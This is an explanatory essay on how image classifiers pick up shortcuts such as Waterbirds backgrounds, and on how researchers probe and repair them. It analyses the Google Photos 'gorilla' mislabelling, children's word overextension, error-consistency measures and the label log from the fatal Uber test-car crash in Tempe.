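Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, compared with 91.4% for the best competing method, which trains the whole network to reduce errors in the worst group. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background is a useful clue when it matches the bird 95% of the time.

The new layer can only reweight features that were already there. Those frozen features must have supplied most of the information, because the balanced set was too small to teach the task alone. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained all the layers from scratch on that set, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%.

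In a second experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues tested the original networks, without refitting them, on birds pasted onto plain grey, which gives no clue to the answer. A network trained on the usual mixture scored 73.8% in the worst group on ordinary test pictures and 93.7% on grey. A network trained without any mismatched pictures went from 38.4% to 94%. Networks trained only on grey pictures did barely better, at 95.5%. The original final layer therefore already used the bird, and did so very well when no background cue interfered.

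The scores also fit this explanation, since the score for a full picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The network recognizes the waterbird, but the forest has a larger effect on the score, as in one of the possible explanations for the missed cow.

The number of errors was a poor guide to what the features encoded. Across eight combinations of training settings, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before the refit, but only from 88.0% to 93.1% after it. Most of the initial difference in accuracy therefore did not reflect a difference in what the networks had learned about birds.

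In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used the same method to examine training procedures meant to raise accuracy on the worst group. One of these procedures raised it from 68.8% to 90.6%. But after a refit, the ordinary network scored 91.1% and the specially trained one 90.0%. The special training seems to have improved the weights in the final layer and left the features about as good as before.

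### What the recovery leaves open

The recovery may reflect what the network learned about birds from ImageNet rather than from Waterbirds. Like most networks in these experiments, it was first trained on ImageNet, which includes many birds. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a final layer to the features of a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. It reached 88.2% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 92.9% for a network also trained on Waterbirds. With a larger network and a larger version of ImageNet, the figures were 94% and 94.3%. They concluded that Waterbirds should not be a main measure of how well a method learns features. Without ImageNet training, Kirichenko and colleagues' network scored 6.9% before the refit and 53.9% after.

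On other datasets, networks can learn the intended feature during the skewed training. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair, and 94% of the blond people are women. A network trained only on these pictures had a worst-group accuracy of 39.8%, which a refit raised to 85.0%. CelebA has over 160,000 training pictures, which probably explains why the network could learn more from it than from Waterbirds.

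In some cases, though, the network really hasn't learned the intended feature. Kirichenko and colleagues made pictures with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which are easy to tell apart, and the bottom half showed a harder pair: 7 or 9, coat or dress, or car or truck. The label followed the bottom half, but in the extreme version the top half always agreed with it. Networks trained from scratch on this version got every picture wrong when the two halves disagreed. After a refit, the network trained with 7s and 9s distinguished them with 99% accuracy, compared with 92% for a network trained only on 0s and 1s, so it had learned something specific to the bottom half. The network trained with cars and trucks did about as well after a refit as one trained only on digits, which scored 61%, not far above guessing. The 7-and-9 network and the car-and-truck network had learned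 different things, even though their error records were identical before the refit.

Recovery is also less complete outside image benchmarks. Refitting the last layer of BERT raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and from 55.6% to 70.1% on detecting toxic comments. Izmailov and colleagues often found that refitting helped little on X-rays of collapsed lungs with and without drains. Those classifiers probably already weighted their features suitably, so their remaining errors probably have another cause.

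The recovery shows that the Waterbirds network encoded the information needed for the label, but it doesn't show that the network had a feature for waterbirds in general. Sagawa and colleagues defined "waterbird" as a grouping of species. A network that encodes the difference between a pelican and a sparrow may not encode that grouping, and the refit could then supply it by learning which species belong together.

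### Limits of probes

Like any probe, a refitted final layer may learn a grouping by itself. A large enough probe with enough examples can learn almost any task if the activations preserve the input in some form.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they built a *control task* by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. The tags follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can only get them right by memorizing which word has which tag. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two results:

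selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predicted parts of speech about equally well, but they are not equally good evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. The probe with 1,000 units could learn meaningless tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy may largely reflect its own capacity. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may just make the word easier to identify.

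The measure also has a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that reached 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. That made it the least selective method compared, but other tests in the same study suggested the opposite. The likely problem is the assumption that activations cannot contain information about random tags. Each word has a fixed tag, so if the activations identify the word, the tag can be partly read from them.

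*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. The right control depends on what else a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from their position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffled the success labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. For Waterbirds, a comparable control would give each species a random label. If a refit learned those labels as easily as "waterbird",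 its success would be evidence that the features encode species, but much weaker evidence for a general waterbird feature.

To test whether a model uses what a probe reads, Elazar and colleagues developed *amnesic probing*, the method behind their BERT results. It starts with a linear probe, whose weights w define a direction in the space of activations. It then subtracts the part of each activation vector z that lies along this direction:

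z′ = z − ((w · z) / (w · w)) w

Other directions may encode the same property, so the researchers fit a new probe to the altered activations and repeat the subtraction until no linear probe can detect the property better than chance. They then pass the altered activations through the rest of the model and compare the output with the original. They don't refit the rest of the model, because that would replace the part whose behaviour is in doubt.

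The effect of removing a property from a model is hard to interpret when that property is correlated with another. In the Waterbirds training set, anything that identifies the bird also predicts the background with 95% accuracy. A probe for the background fitted to those pictures might pick up the bird too, and subtracting the probe's direction would then damage the model's information about both. Fitting the probe to balanced pictures reduces the problem. *ICON decomposition* (2026) argues that testing one concept at a time is misleading, and instead divides the variation in each layer among all the listed concepts, the outcome, and a remainder that none of them explains. A large remainder would be a sign to an auditor that the list is incomplete.

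A failed probe is not conclusive either. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) notes that information can affect a network's output before a linear probe can easily read it, so an auditor who probes one layer and finds nothing may have looked too early.

### Where the shortcut sits in the network

Even if a new final layer repairs most of the errors, the fault may not lie in that layer alone. To locate it, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, made a clean version of Waterbirds with random backgrounds and a skewed version in which the background almost always matched the bird. They trained networks in parallel so that some layers learned from clean pictures and others from skewed ones, then measured errors on clean test pictures. The results for ResNet-18 are below, and the two middle figures are calculated from the shares of the damage that the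 paper reports.

| Earlier layers trained on | Final layer trained on | Error on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | Clean pictures | 2.1% |
| Clean pictures | Skewed pictures | about 2% |
| Skewed pictures | Clean pictures | about 7% |
| Skewed pictures | Skewed pictures | 18.2% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov separate two effects of skewed training on the earlier layers. *Encoding of the spurious feature* is the extra error these layers cause when the final layer also learns from skewed pictures, which here is about 16 points, or essentially all the damage. *Forgetting of the core feature* is the extra error that remains when the final layer learns from clean pictures, which is about 5 points, or a third of the damage.

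Retraining the final layer on clean pictures removed between 67% and 80% of the damage across the four networks tested, which agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' result. But the final layer was not the only cause. A final layer trained on skewed pictures did almost no harm when the earlier layers had been trained on clean ones. It relied on the background only when the earlier layers had made the background prominent. The remaining 20% to 33% of the damage suggests that skewed training also made the bird itself harder to identify from the earlier layers' output. Tsoy and Konstantinov attribute the rest of the forgetting to the final layer, although "disuse" may be a better word for that part, since a new final layer recovers it.

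The location of the encoding also varied with the shortcut. For hair colour and gender, about 60% of the encoding arose in the block of layers just before the final one. When the shortcut was small digits added to the corner of ordinary photographs, more of the encoding arose earlier. A repair that targets one fixed layer is therefore unlikely to work for every shortcut.

Le and colleagues looked for the shortcut in individual neurons in the second-to-last layer. For each neuron, they made a heat map of the image regions that influenced it, then scored the neuron by the fraction of the highlighted area that fell on the spurious feature. In the ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds, the average score was 0.45. Refitting the final layer raised worst-group accuracy from 46% to 82% and set about half of the layer's weights to zero, but the neurons still in use had an average score of 0.42. The refit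 had found a better combination of neurons, many of which respond to both bird and background, rather than simply discarding the neurons that responded to the background.

This mixing makes it hard to remove a shortcut. Le and colleagues also studied photographs of skin lesions, in which coloured patches appear beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. Their network recognized 57% of malignant lesions without a patch, but only 37% when the researchers inserted one. Disconnecting the neurons that focused most on the patches raised the 37% only to 40%. They then searched the trained network for a smaller one that worked on pictures without patches. The smaller network recognized malignant lesions almost equally well with and without patches, but accuracy on those without fell from 57% to about 49%. Some connections that carried information about patches apparently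 also helped the network recognize cancer.

Like the saliency maps of X-rays, these heat maps show where a neuron responds but not which property it responds to. They were also less informative for vision transformers, a newer type of network that combines information from across the whole image. The transformer's average score on Waterbirds was only 0.14, and no clear group of background neurons appeared. Yet the network still relied on the background, and a refit raised its worst-group accuracy from 66% to 86%.

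*Representation Is Not Reliance*, a 2026 paper, compares a model that learned a shortcut with one trained without it. The researchers used an automatic method to find visual patterns in the first model that might serve as shortcuts, and followed them from layer to layer. They found the same patterns in the second model, still distinct and tied to particular regions of the image. The patterns predicted the label again once the researchers restored the biased data. A model can therefore encode a shortcut that it never learned to rely on, much as the photograph network encoded race without training on X-rays. Weakening the image regions that carried the patterns changed the first model's reliance on them.

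### Why networks use the background at all

In the training data, the bird predicts the label perfectly and the background predicts it only 95% of the time, so the labels alone give a network no reason to use the background. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) explains why a network may use it anyway in terms of two properties of a feature: *predictivity*, which is how well the feature indicates the label, and *availability*, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. The researchers generated data in which they could vary the two independently, and found that networks sometimes rely on a more available feature even when another is more predictive. In their mathematical analysis, this bias arises in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, but not in a purely linear network. The bias therefore seems to come partly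 from how nonlinear networks learn, and better labels alone would not remove it. They also found that image networks in practical use rely on irrelevant features more than the statistics of the data would justify.

Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the Waterbirds task: they had networks label the background, with the bird as the misleading feature. The networks were misled about as badly. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, and it rose to 93.1% when the researchers removed the bird. Backgrounds in Waterbirds therefore cannot mislead networks only because they are easier to see than birds. Once a feature is fairly easy to detect, a strong correlation with the label may be enough for a network to use it, especially if the network can memorize the few exceptions.

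*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) supports part of this explanation. In its experiments, a feature's measured availability rose with its correlation to the label, so the two properties are harder to separate in practice than in theory. It also found a second shortcut in Waterbirds that Sagawa and colleagues did not plant deliberately. Most of the training birds are landbirds, so a model that favours "landbird" is often right. Errors in the worst group, waterbirds on land, therefore combine the effects of the planted background shortcut and this accidental one, which would help to explain why ResNet-18 missed 54% of them but only 22% of landbirds on water.

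When bird type and background always match in the training pictures, the labels don't indicate which of the two the designers want the model to use. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a version of Waterbirds with no mismatched training pictures to study whether people can specify the intended feature through the network's internal representations instead. The dataset suits this purpose because the researchers know the true bird type and background for every picture.

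### Finding a shortcut that nobody planted

Most experiments with Waterbirds depend on knowing that the background is the problem, because a balanced set requires background labels. In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) try to avoid needing these labels by starting from the model's mistakes. They collect one set of pictures that the model wrongly classifies as "waterbird" and another that it correctly classifies as "waterbird". They then search the model's features for a few directions that both sets share and that are enough on their own to produce that answer. Finally, they refit the last layer so that these directions no longer predict the label.

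The method treats whatever the two sets share as irrelevant to the class. This is reasonable when a forest bird appears over a lake, but less so when a landbird looks like a duck, because the shared feature may be a legitimate sign of a waterbird that misleads in that one case. The mistakes narrow the search, but someone still has to check what the shared directions represent.

Any method that starts from mistakes also needs the revealing mistakes to occur. Half of the Waterbirds test pictures pair a bird with the wrong background, so errors are plentiful, but ordinary test sets may contain no such pictures. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, therefore look for shortcuts in the weights of the final layer. They use a model such as CLIP, which represents images and words in the same space, and set the initial weights for each class to the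 representation of its name. After training, they check which unrelated concepts the weights have moved towards. For the ImageNet class "fire truck", one was firemen.

To test it, they used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of firemen with a peafowl. The model labelled all of the first set correctly but only 5.3% of the second set, and it labelled 93.4% of the second set as fire trucks. An ordinary collection of photographs is unlikely to include a peafowl among firemen, so this shortcut could have remained in the model without causing any recorded errors.

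## The photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas

People who use a commercial product usually see only its output, whereas researchers who study Waterbirds can inspect the network, retrain it and choose the test pictures. In late June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software engineer in Brooklyn, was looking through Google Photos, which Google had launched the month before. The app sorted his pictures into folders by what they showed, and it had labelled one of the folders "gorillas". That folder held more than 80 pictures he had taken of a friend at a concert nearly a year earlier, according to The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren’t Racist?* (2021). Alciné and his friend are both Black. Racists have compared Black people to apes for centuries, so the label was deeply offensive as well as wrong.

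The eighty errors are little more evidence of what the model had learned than a single error would be, because the pictures all show one person at one concert and so share her appearance, the lighting and probably the camera. The app did better on Alciné's other pictures. WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015) reports that it recognized his brother's graduation. In a tweet quoted in HuffPost's *Google Apologizes For Tagging Photos Of Black People As ‘Gorillas'* (2015), he wrote that "it's only photos I have with her" that got the label.

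### How Google blocked the label

Google apologized, and WNYC reported that the company resolved the problem within 14 hours. According to a USA Today report archived in the AI Incident Database, Google's first fix didn't work, so it stopped giving any photo the "gorilla" tag. Blocking the tag was much quicker than correcting the model, but it left the model unrepaired. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told WNYC that people might need to give a machine thousands or millions of examples to correct all its different types of errors.

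Two news organizations later tested the app. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) used 40,000 images that included many animals, and The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) used 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. Both found that Google Photos recognized most animals but not some primates.

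| Search term in Google Photos | WIRED, 2018 | The New York Times, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | No results | No results |
| Chimpanzee | No results | No results |
| Monkey | No results | No results |
| Baboon | Found | No results |
| Orangutan | Found | No results |
| Lemur | Not reported | Found |

The block therefore seems to have grown between the two tests. Google confirmed the block both times. In 2023, a spokesman said the company had prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, told the newspaper she had supported removing the label, "at least for a while".

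Google's statements show that the company had switched off the "gorilla" label, but a model that had never learned what a gorilla looks like would have produced the same search results. The New York Times also got empty results from other companies' apps, probably for different reasons. Microsoft OneDrive found no animals of any kind, so its failure wasn't specific to gorillas. Apple's app found lemurs and most other animals but no monkeys or apes, which suggests a block like Google's, though Apple declined to comment. The app's only result for "gorilla" was a picture of a roll of Gorilla Tape with the name printed on it.

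The newspaper also gave Google Lens, a tool that searches the web with a photo, a picture of a gorilla. Lens didn't name the animal, but the similar pictures it returned were of other gorillas. This is good evidence that Lens encoded something gorilla pictures have in common. It doesn't show how well Lens could tell gorillas from people, and Lens is a different product from Google Photos.

It is less clear whether the block is still in place. The Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, an undated web page, states that it is but doesn't describe a test. Google has also changed the search itself. *9 fun questions to try asking Google Photos* (McHugh-Johnson, 2026) describes Ask Photos, which uses Google's Gemini models to search a user's pictures. Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (March 2026) reported that users would get a switch to return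 to the classic search. The 2023 results predate these changes, so they do not show whether either search can find a gorilla today.

### Four explanations that outsiders could not test

The most common explanation is that the training data contained too few dark-skinned people. Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology gave this explanation to The New York Times in 2023. They added that Google had missed the problem because it hadn't asked enough employees to try the feature before release. Their account deserves some weight because they knew the system, but it is based on memory rather than an experiment.

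Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, gave a different emphasis in tweets quoted in The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (2015). He wrote that obscured faces can cause such problems, and that different skin tones and lighting need different contrast processing. He also wrote that the software used to tag people of all races as dogs "for similar reasons". Concert photos are likely to have poor light and half-hidden faces.

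Google's own description of an earlier system makes this plausible. Rosenberg (2013), in *Improving Photo Search*, described how the company built photo search for Google+, its social network at the time. The engineers trained the system on pictures from the web, which are often carefully composed, although users would apply it to casual snapshots. Rosenberg reported that it handled the difference well. A model can work well on average and still fail on dark, crowded pictures, but he did not report results for those, and Google may have changed much of the system by 2015.

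A third possibility is that the app displayed labels too readily. It shows a label if the classifier's score for that label is above some threshold, so users see many doubtful guesses if the threshold is low. Google was aware of the general problem in 2013, when its engineers started with about 2,000 categories and launched with the 1,100 that had the highest *precision*, which is the share of pictures given a label that really belong to it. But a category can have high precision overall and still fail on a small group of people, much as the collapsed-lung model had a good overall score despite its failures on patients without a drain.

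Finally, the model may have merged two categories, so that its learned concept of a gorilla included some or all dark-skinned people. The Museum of Failure presents a version of this as fact, writing that biased training data taught the system "to see skin tone as an indicator of species". Alciné's tweet is evidence against the broadest version, because if dark skin had been enough to trigger the label, the app should also have applied it to the pictures of him without his friend. A narrower merger, such as one limited to dark-skinned faces in poor light, would fit what he saw.

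These explanations can all be true at once. A shortage of dark-skinned faces in the training data could have led the model to merge the categories in poor light, and a low threshold could then have let the app show Alciné the label. Google could have tested each explanation. If poor lighting contributed to the error, brightening the concert pictures should have removed the label, and light-skinned people at the same concert might have been mislabelled too. If the threshold was too low, the scores for "gorilla" should have been only just above it. To test the training-data explanation, Google would have had to retrain the model with more pictures of Black people and run it on the same photos.

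Google has not published any such test of the 2015 model, and outsiders had neither the scores nor the training data. They also couldn't look for more examples once the company had blocked the label. A person familiar with a later incident told The New York Times that, years after the first error, a Nest security camera Google was testing internally mistook some Black people for animals. The later incident makes it less likely that the first error was peculiar to one concert, but it is consistent with all four explanations.

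In 2020, outsiders ran a counterfactual test on another Google image-labelling service. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* reports that the service gave the label "gun" to a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer. When the testers laid a light colour over the hand, the label changed to "monocular". Since nothing else in the picture had changed, the edit must have caused the new label. The test does not show how often this would happen with other pictures, or why. Google responded by requiring a higher certainty before the service showed "gun", which changes what users see but not what the model has learned.

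Researchers can test publicly available models much more thoroughly. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) tested CLIP-type models on a research collection of face photographs, having them choose between "human being" and seven offensive labels. A model trained on 400 million web images chose "human being" only 18.6% of the time, and one trained on 2 billion did so only 9.4% of the time, with most of the probability going to "criminal" and "suspicious person". The shift towards "criminal" was especially strong for Black faces. Evidently, more data of the same kind doesn't prevent offensive labels. These results don't directly test the former employees' explanation, because they blamed the shortage of Black people in the data, not its overall size.

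*DataComp* (2023) used similar labels on two other collections of faces and found that its models labelled at most 0.1% of people as animals in any group defined by race and gender. Some of these models had trained on pictures with the faces blurred, so a lack of clear faces in training does not always lead to this error. The models did assign crime-related labels to a significant share of people. Both studies made the models choose from a short list of labels, so the results don't show what a model would call a person without such a list. An app that wrongly labelled only one in ten million pictures of people would still make about 100 such errors in a billion pictures, and outsiders would hear about only some of them.

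### Children who call a cow "dog"

Young children often apply a word too broadly, for example by calling a cow "dog". Rosenberg's photo search made a similar mistake when it labelled a donkey as a dog. Psychologists have long asked whether a child who calls a cow "dog" believes that cows are dogs. She might use "dog" to mean something like "four-legged animal". Or she might know that the animals are different but use the closest word she has, because she does not know the word "cow" or cannot recall it in time.

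Naigles and Gelman (1995), in *Overextensions in comprehension and production revisited*, studied this with a method called preferential looking. A child sees two pictures side by side, such as a dog and a cow, and hears a name. The researchers measure which picture she looks at. Because she doesn't have to speak, difficulty in finding or pronouncing a word can't affect the result. They found that children who misname an animal may still look at the right picture when they hear its name.

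Such a child can tell dogs from cows but has made a naming error. If she couldn't tell them apart, she would have no reason to look at one picture more than the other on hearing "cow". She might succeed without knowing the word "cow", by reasoning that the dog already has a name and the new word must belong to the other animal, but she would still have to recognize that the other animal is not a dog. Looking at the dog on hearing "dog" is weaker evidence, because a child whose word covers both animals might still prefer the dog as the more typical example.

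The corresponding test for a photo model would take one picture of a gorilla and one of a dark-skinned person and check which gets the higher score for "gorilla". Over many such pairs, the share in which the gorilla picture scores higher is the AUC, the measure researchers used for the pneumonia classifiers. A value close to 1 would mean that the model distinguishes the two very well and that the threshold, or a few unusual pictures, produced the error. A value close to 0.5 would mean that the "gorilla" score barely separates them. The model might still encode the difference in its activations, but finding out would require a probe.

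The choice of pictures matters as much in this test as in the experiments with children. The model could tell gorillas in daylight from people at a concert by the scenery alone, so the pairs should have similar lighting and backgrounds. The tester should also repeat the comparison with light-skinned people. If the AUC were 0.999 for them and 0.95 for dark-skinned people, the model would be able to distinguish both groups from gorillas, but less reliably for dark-skinned people.

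Users of Google Photos in 2015 could not run this test, even though they could search for "gorilla", which resembles the child's task of finding the picture that goes with a word. The search would have depended on labels the app had already assigned, so it would have repeated the naming error instead of providing an independent measure.

### When the answer key is wrong

Some apparent overextensions are correct answers. ImageNet originally gave each photograph only one label. If a photograph shows a laptop on a desk and its label is "desk", a model that answers "laptop" is marked wrong. Researchers later made a version of the test that accepts several labels per photograph, and the best models were about 97% accurate on it.

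In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed by hand every answer from a few of these top models that was still marked wrong. They judged that nearly half were not mistakes, in some cases because the model had given a valid label that the answer key lacked. Some categories also have no sharp boundary, which is the harder problem the title refers to. A photograph can't settle when a ring of dough becomes a bagel, so a model that draws the line earlier than the answer key has not clearly failed to learn the concept.

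But Vasudevan and colleagues also found that 40% of the mistakes were obviously wrong to human reviewers, and they collected 68 of the worst into a separate test.

The share of false mistakes depends on how good the model is. Suppose the answer key marks a correct answer as wrong on 1.5% of pictures. False mistakes would then make up about one in twenty of the recorded errors for a model with a measured error rate of 30%, and half for a model with a rate of 3%. So as models improve, auditors should be more suspicious of the label when they find a new mistake. There is no such doubt about Alciné's pictures, because "gorilla" would not be a correct label for his friend under any reasonable answer key.

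### Whether two systems make the same mistakes

Rosenberg wrote that the errors of Google's 2013 system often seemed reasonable, of the type that a person might make. A few examples cannot establish this, because the goat mistaken for a dog is easier to remember than errors that resemble nothing. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a way to measure it, called *error consistency*. They show the same pictures to two systems, or to a system and a person, and count how often both are right or both are wrong. This is the observed agreement. Two accurate systems will agree often even if their errors have nothing to do with each other, so the measure corrects for chance:

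κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 0 means the two agree only as often as expected from their accuracies, and a κ of 1 means they get exactly the same pictures wrong. Negative values mean they agree less often than chance.

For example, suppose that one classifier has an accuracy of 0.8 and another 0.7. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of the pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.62. If the observed agreement is 0.81, then

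κ = (0.81 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.19 / 0.38 = 0.5

With these numbers, the two classifiers would both fail on the same 155 of 1,000 test pictures, compared with 60 by chance. Their κ could not reach 1, because one makes more errors than the other. Even if the better classifier failed only on pictures that the worse one also got wrong, the agreement would be 0.9 and κ about 0.74.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found that image networks of different designs made remarkably similar errors, but that the errors of networks and people overlapped little more than chance would predict. A follow-up, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), tested 52 models and still found a substantial gap, although models trained on much larger datasets often made more human-like errors.

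More recent studies have measured this in language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend using a refined version of κ that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The original κ would count it as agreement if one classifier called a cow "dog" and another called it "sofa", because both are wrong.

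Shared errors are weak evidence of shared concepts. Two systems may fail on the same picture because it is blurred, or because they learned from the same photographs. Faults in the answer key also produce shared errors. Suppose that two models each have a measured accuracy of 97%, and that half of each model's measured errors come from the same faults in the key. Their κ would be about 0.49 even if their real errors were independent.

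A low κ can be more informative, because two systems that use the same features in the same way should fail on mostly the same pictures. If they don't, they probably work differently. The comparison needs a baseline, since people also differ from each other and may answer differently on a second attempt.

In May 2015, a month before Alciné's tweet, Flickr's automatic tagging system drew criticism for labelling pictures of Black people "ape" and "animal", as The Guardian reported. The Google Photos and Flickr systems may have learned the same bad category, or they may have had similar gaps in their training data or similar trouble with dark pictures. Even calculating κ would require running both original models on the same photographs.

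## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe

After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, investigators obtained a log of the labels its software gave her in the seconds before the crash. In the "gorilla" case, nobody outside Google saw the scores behind the label.

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV driven by software that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*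 (2019) that the probable cause was the employee's distraction and that Uber's inadequate safety practices were among the contributing factors.

The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software used them to detect objects and gave each object one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted where the object would go and changed the car's course if their paths would cross. The NTSB built this timeline from Uber's data:

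| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
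| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before the impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg to the right, the direction she was walking. At 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency for the first time but did not start to brake. One second later, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The employee took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

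### The rules around the classifier

The label affected the predicted path because the software based its predictions on a typical goal for that type of object and on the object's earlier positions. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along the lane. "Other" objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated Herzberg as a new object. She was crossing the road the whole time, but the software kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the left lane.

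The label remained "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, long enough for a person to walk about a metre and a half. The software still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, so the discarded positions don't fully explain its mistake. It apparently gave more weight to the goal it assumed she had than to the movement it had measured, although the log doesn't show how it combined the two.

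The correct label would not have fully solved the problem either, because the software assigned pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that the software could still predict a pedestrian's path from their measured speed, but only if it continuously kept the label "pedestrian". Uber could have foreseen the need for a better rule. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its test drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks.

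Uber's engineers had also built in the one-second delay before emergency braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They expected the employee to step in if the danger was real. The delay applied when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. If the car still could not avoid the collision within those limits after the delay, the software did not brake hard to soften the impact.

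The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how much each fault mattered. Removing the delay alone would have achieved little, because if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's braking limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. But when the label first became "bicycle", the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres. A correct path prediction at that moment would probably have prevented the crash, even with the wrong label.

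The NTSB doesn't describe how Uber made the classifier, but engineers normally train this kind of component on labelled sensor data, so the wrong labels probably came from a learned model. The rules for discarding positions, assigning goals and delaying the brakes were design decisions, though, and they were much of the reason the wrong labels led to a collision.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with different walking speeds and angles. The emergency braking avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

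### Whether the car lacked the concept

KPBS (2019) reported that the car "did not recognize her as a jaywalking pedestrian". This alone does not show that the car had no concept of a person with a bicycle.

The log supports part of this, because the classifier did handle Herzberg badly. In 5.6 seconds it never labeled her "pedestrian". It labeled her "bicycle", which was at least half right, but changed the label to "other" after about a second.

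The log shows that the car's radar detected her from about 350 feet away, so the car did not fail to notice her. The missing concept probably does not fully explain the crash either, since a better prediction for a "bicycle" would probably have saved her. The software did have a pedestrian category and could identify pedestrians in general, according to the NTSB's analysis.

We cannot tell from the log what the classifier encoded about her, because it contains labels but no activations or scores. The software had no label for a person pushing a bicycle, so even a classifier that distinguished such people perfectly would have had to choose from the same four labels. If "pedestrian" and "bicycle" had nearly equal scores, small changes in the input could have made the label switch between them. But this is a poor explanation for the earlier switching between "vehicle" and "other".

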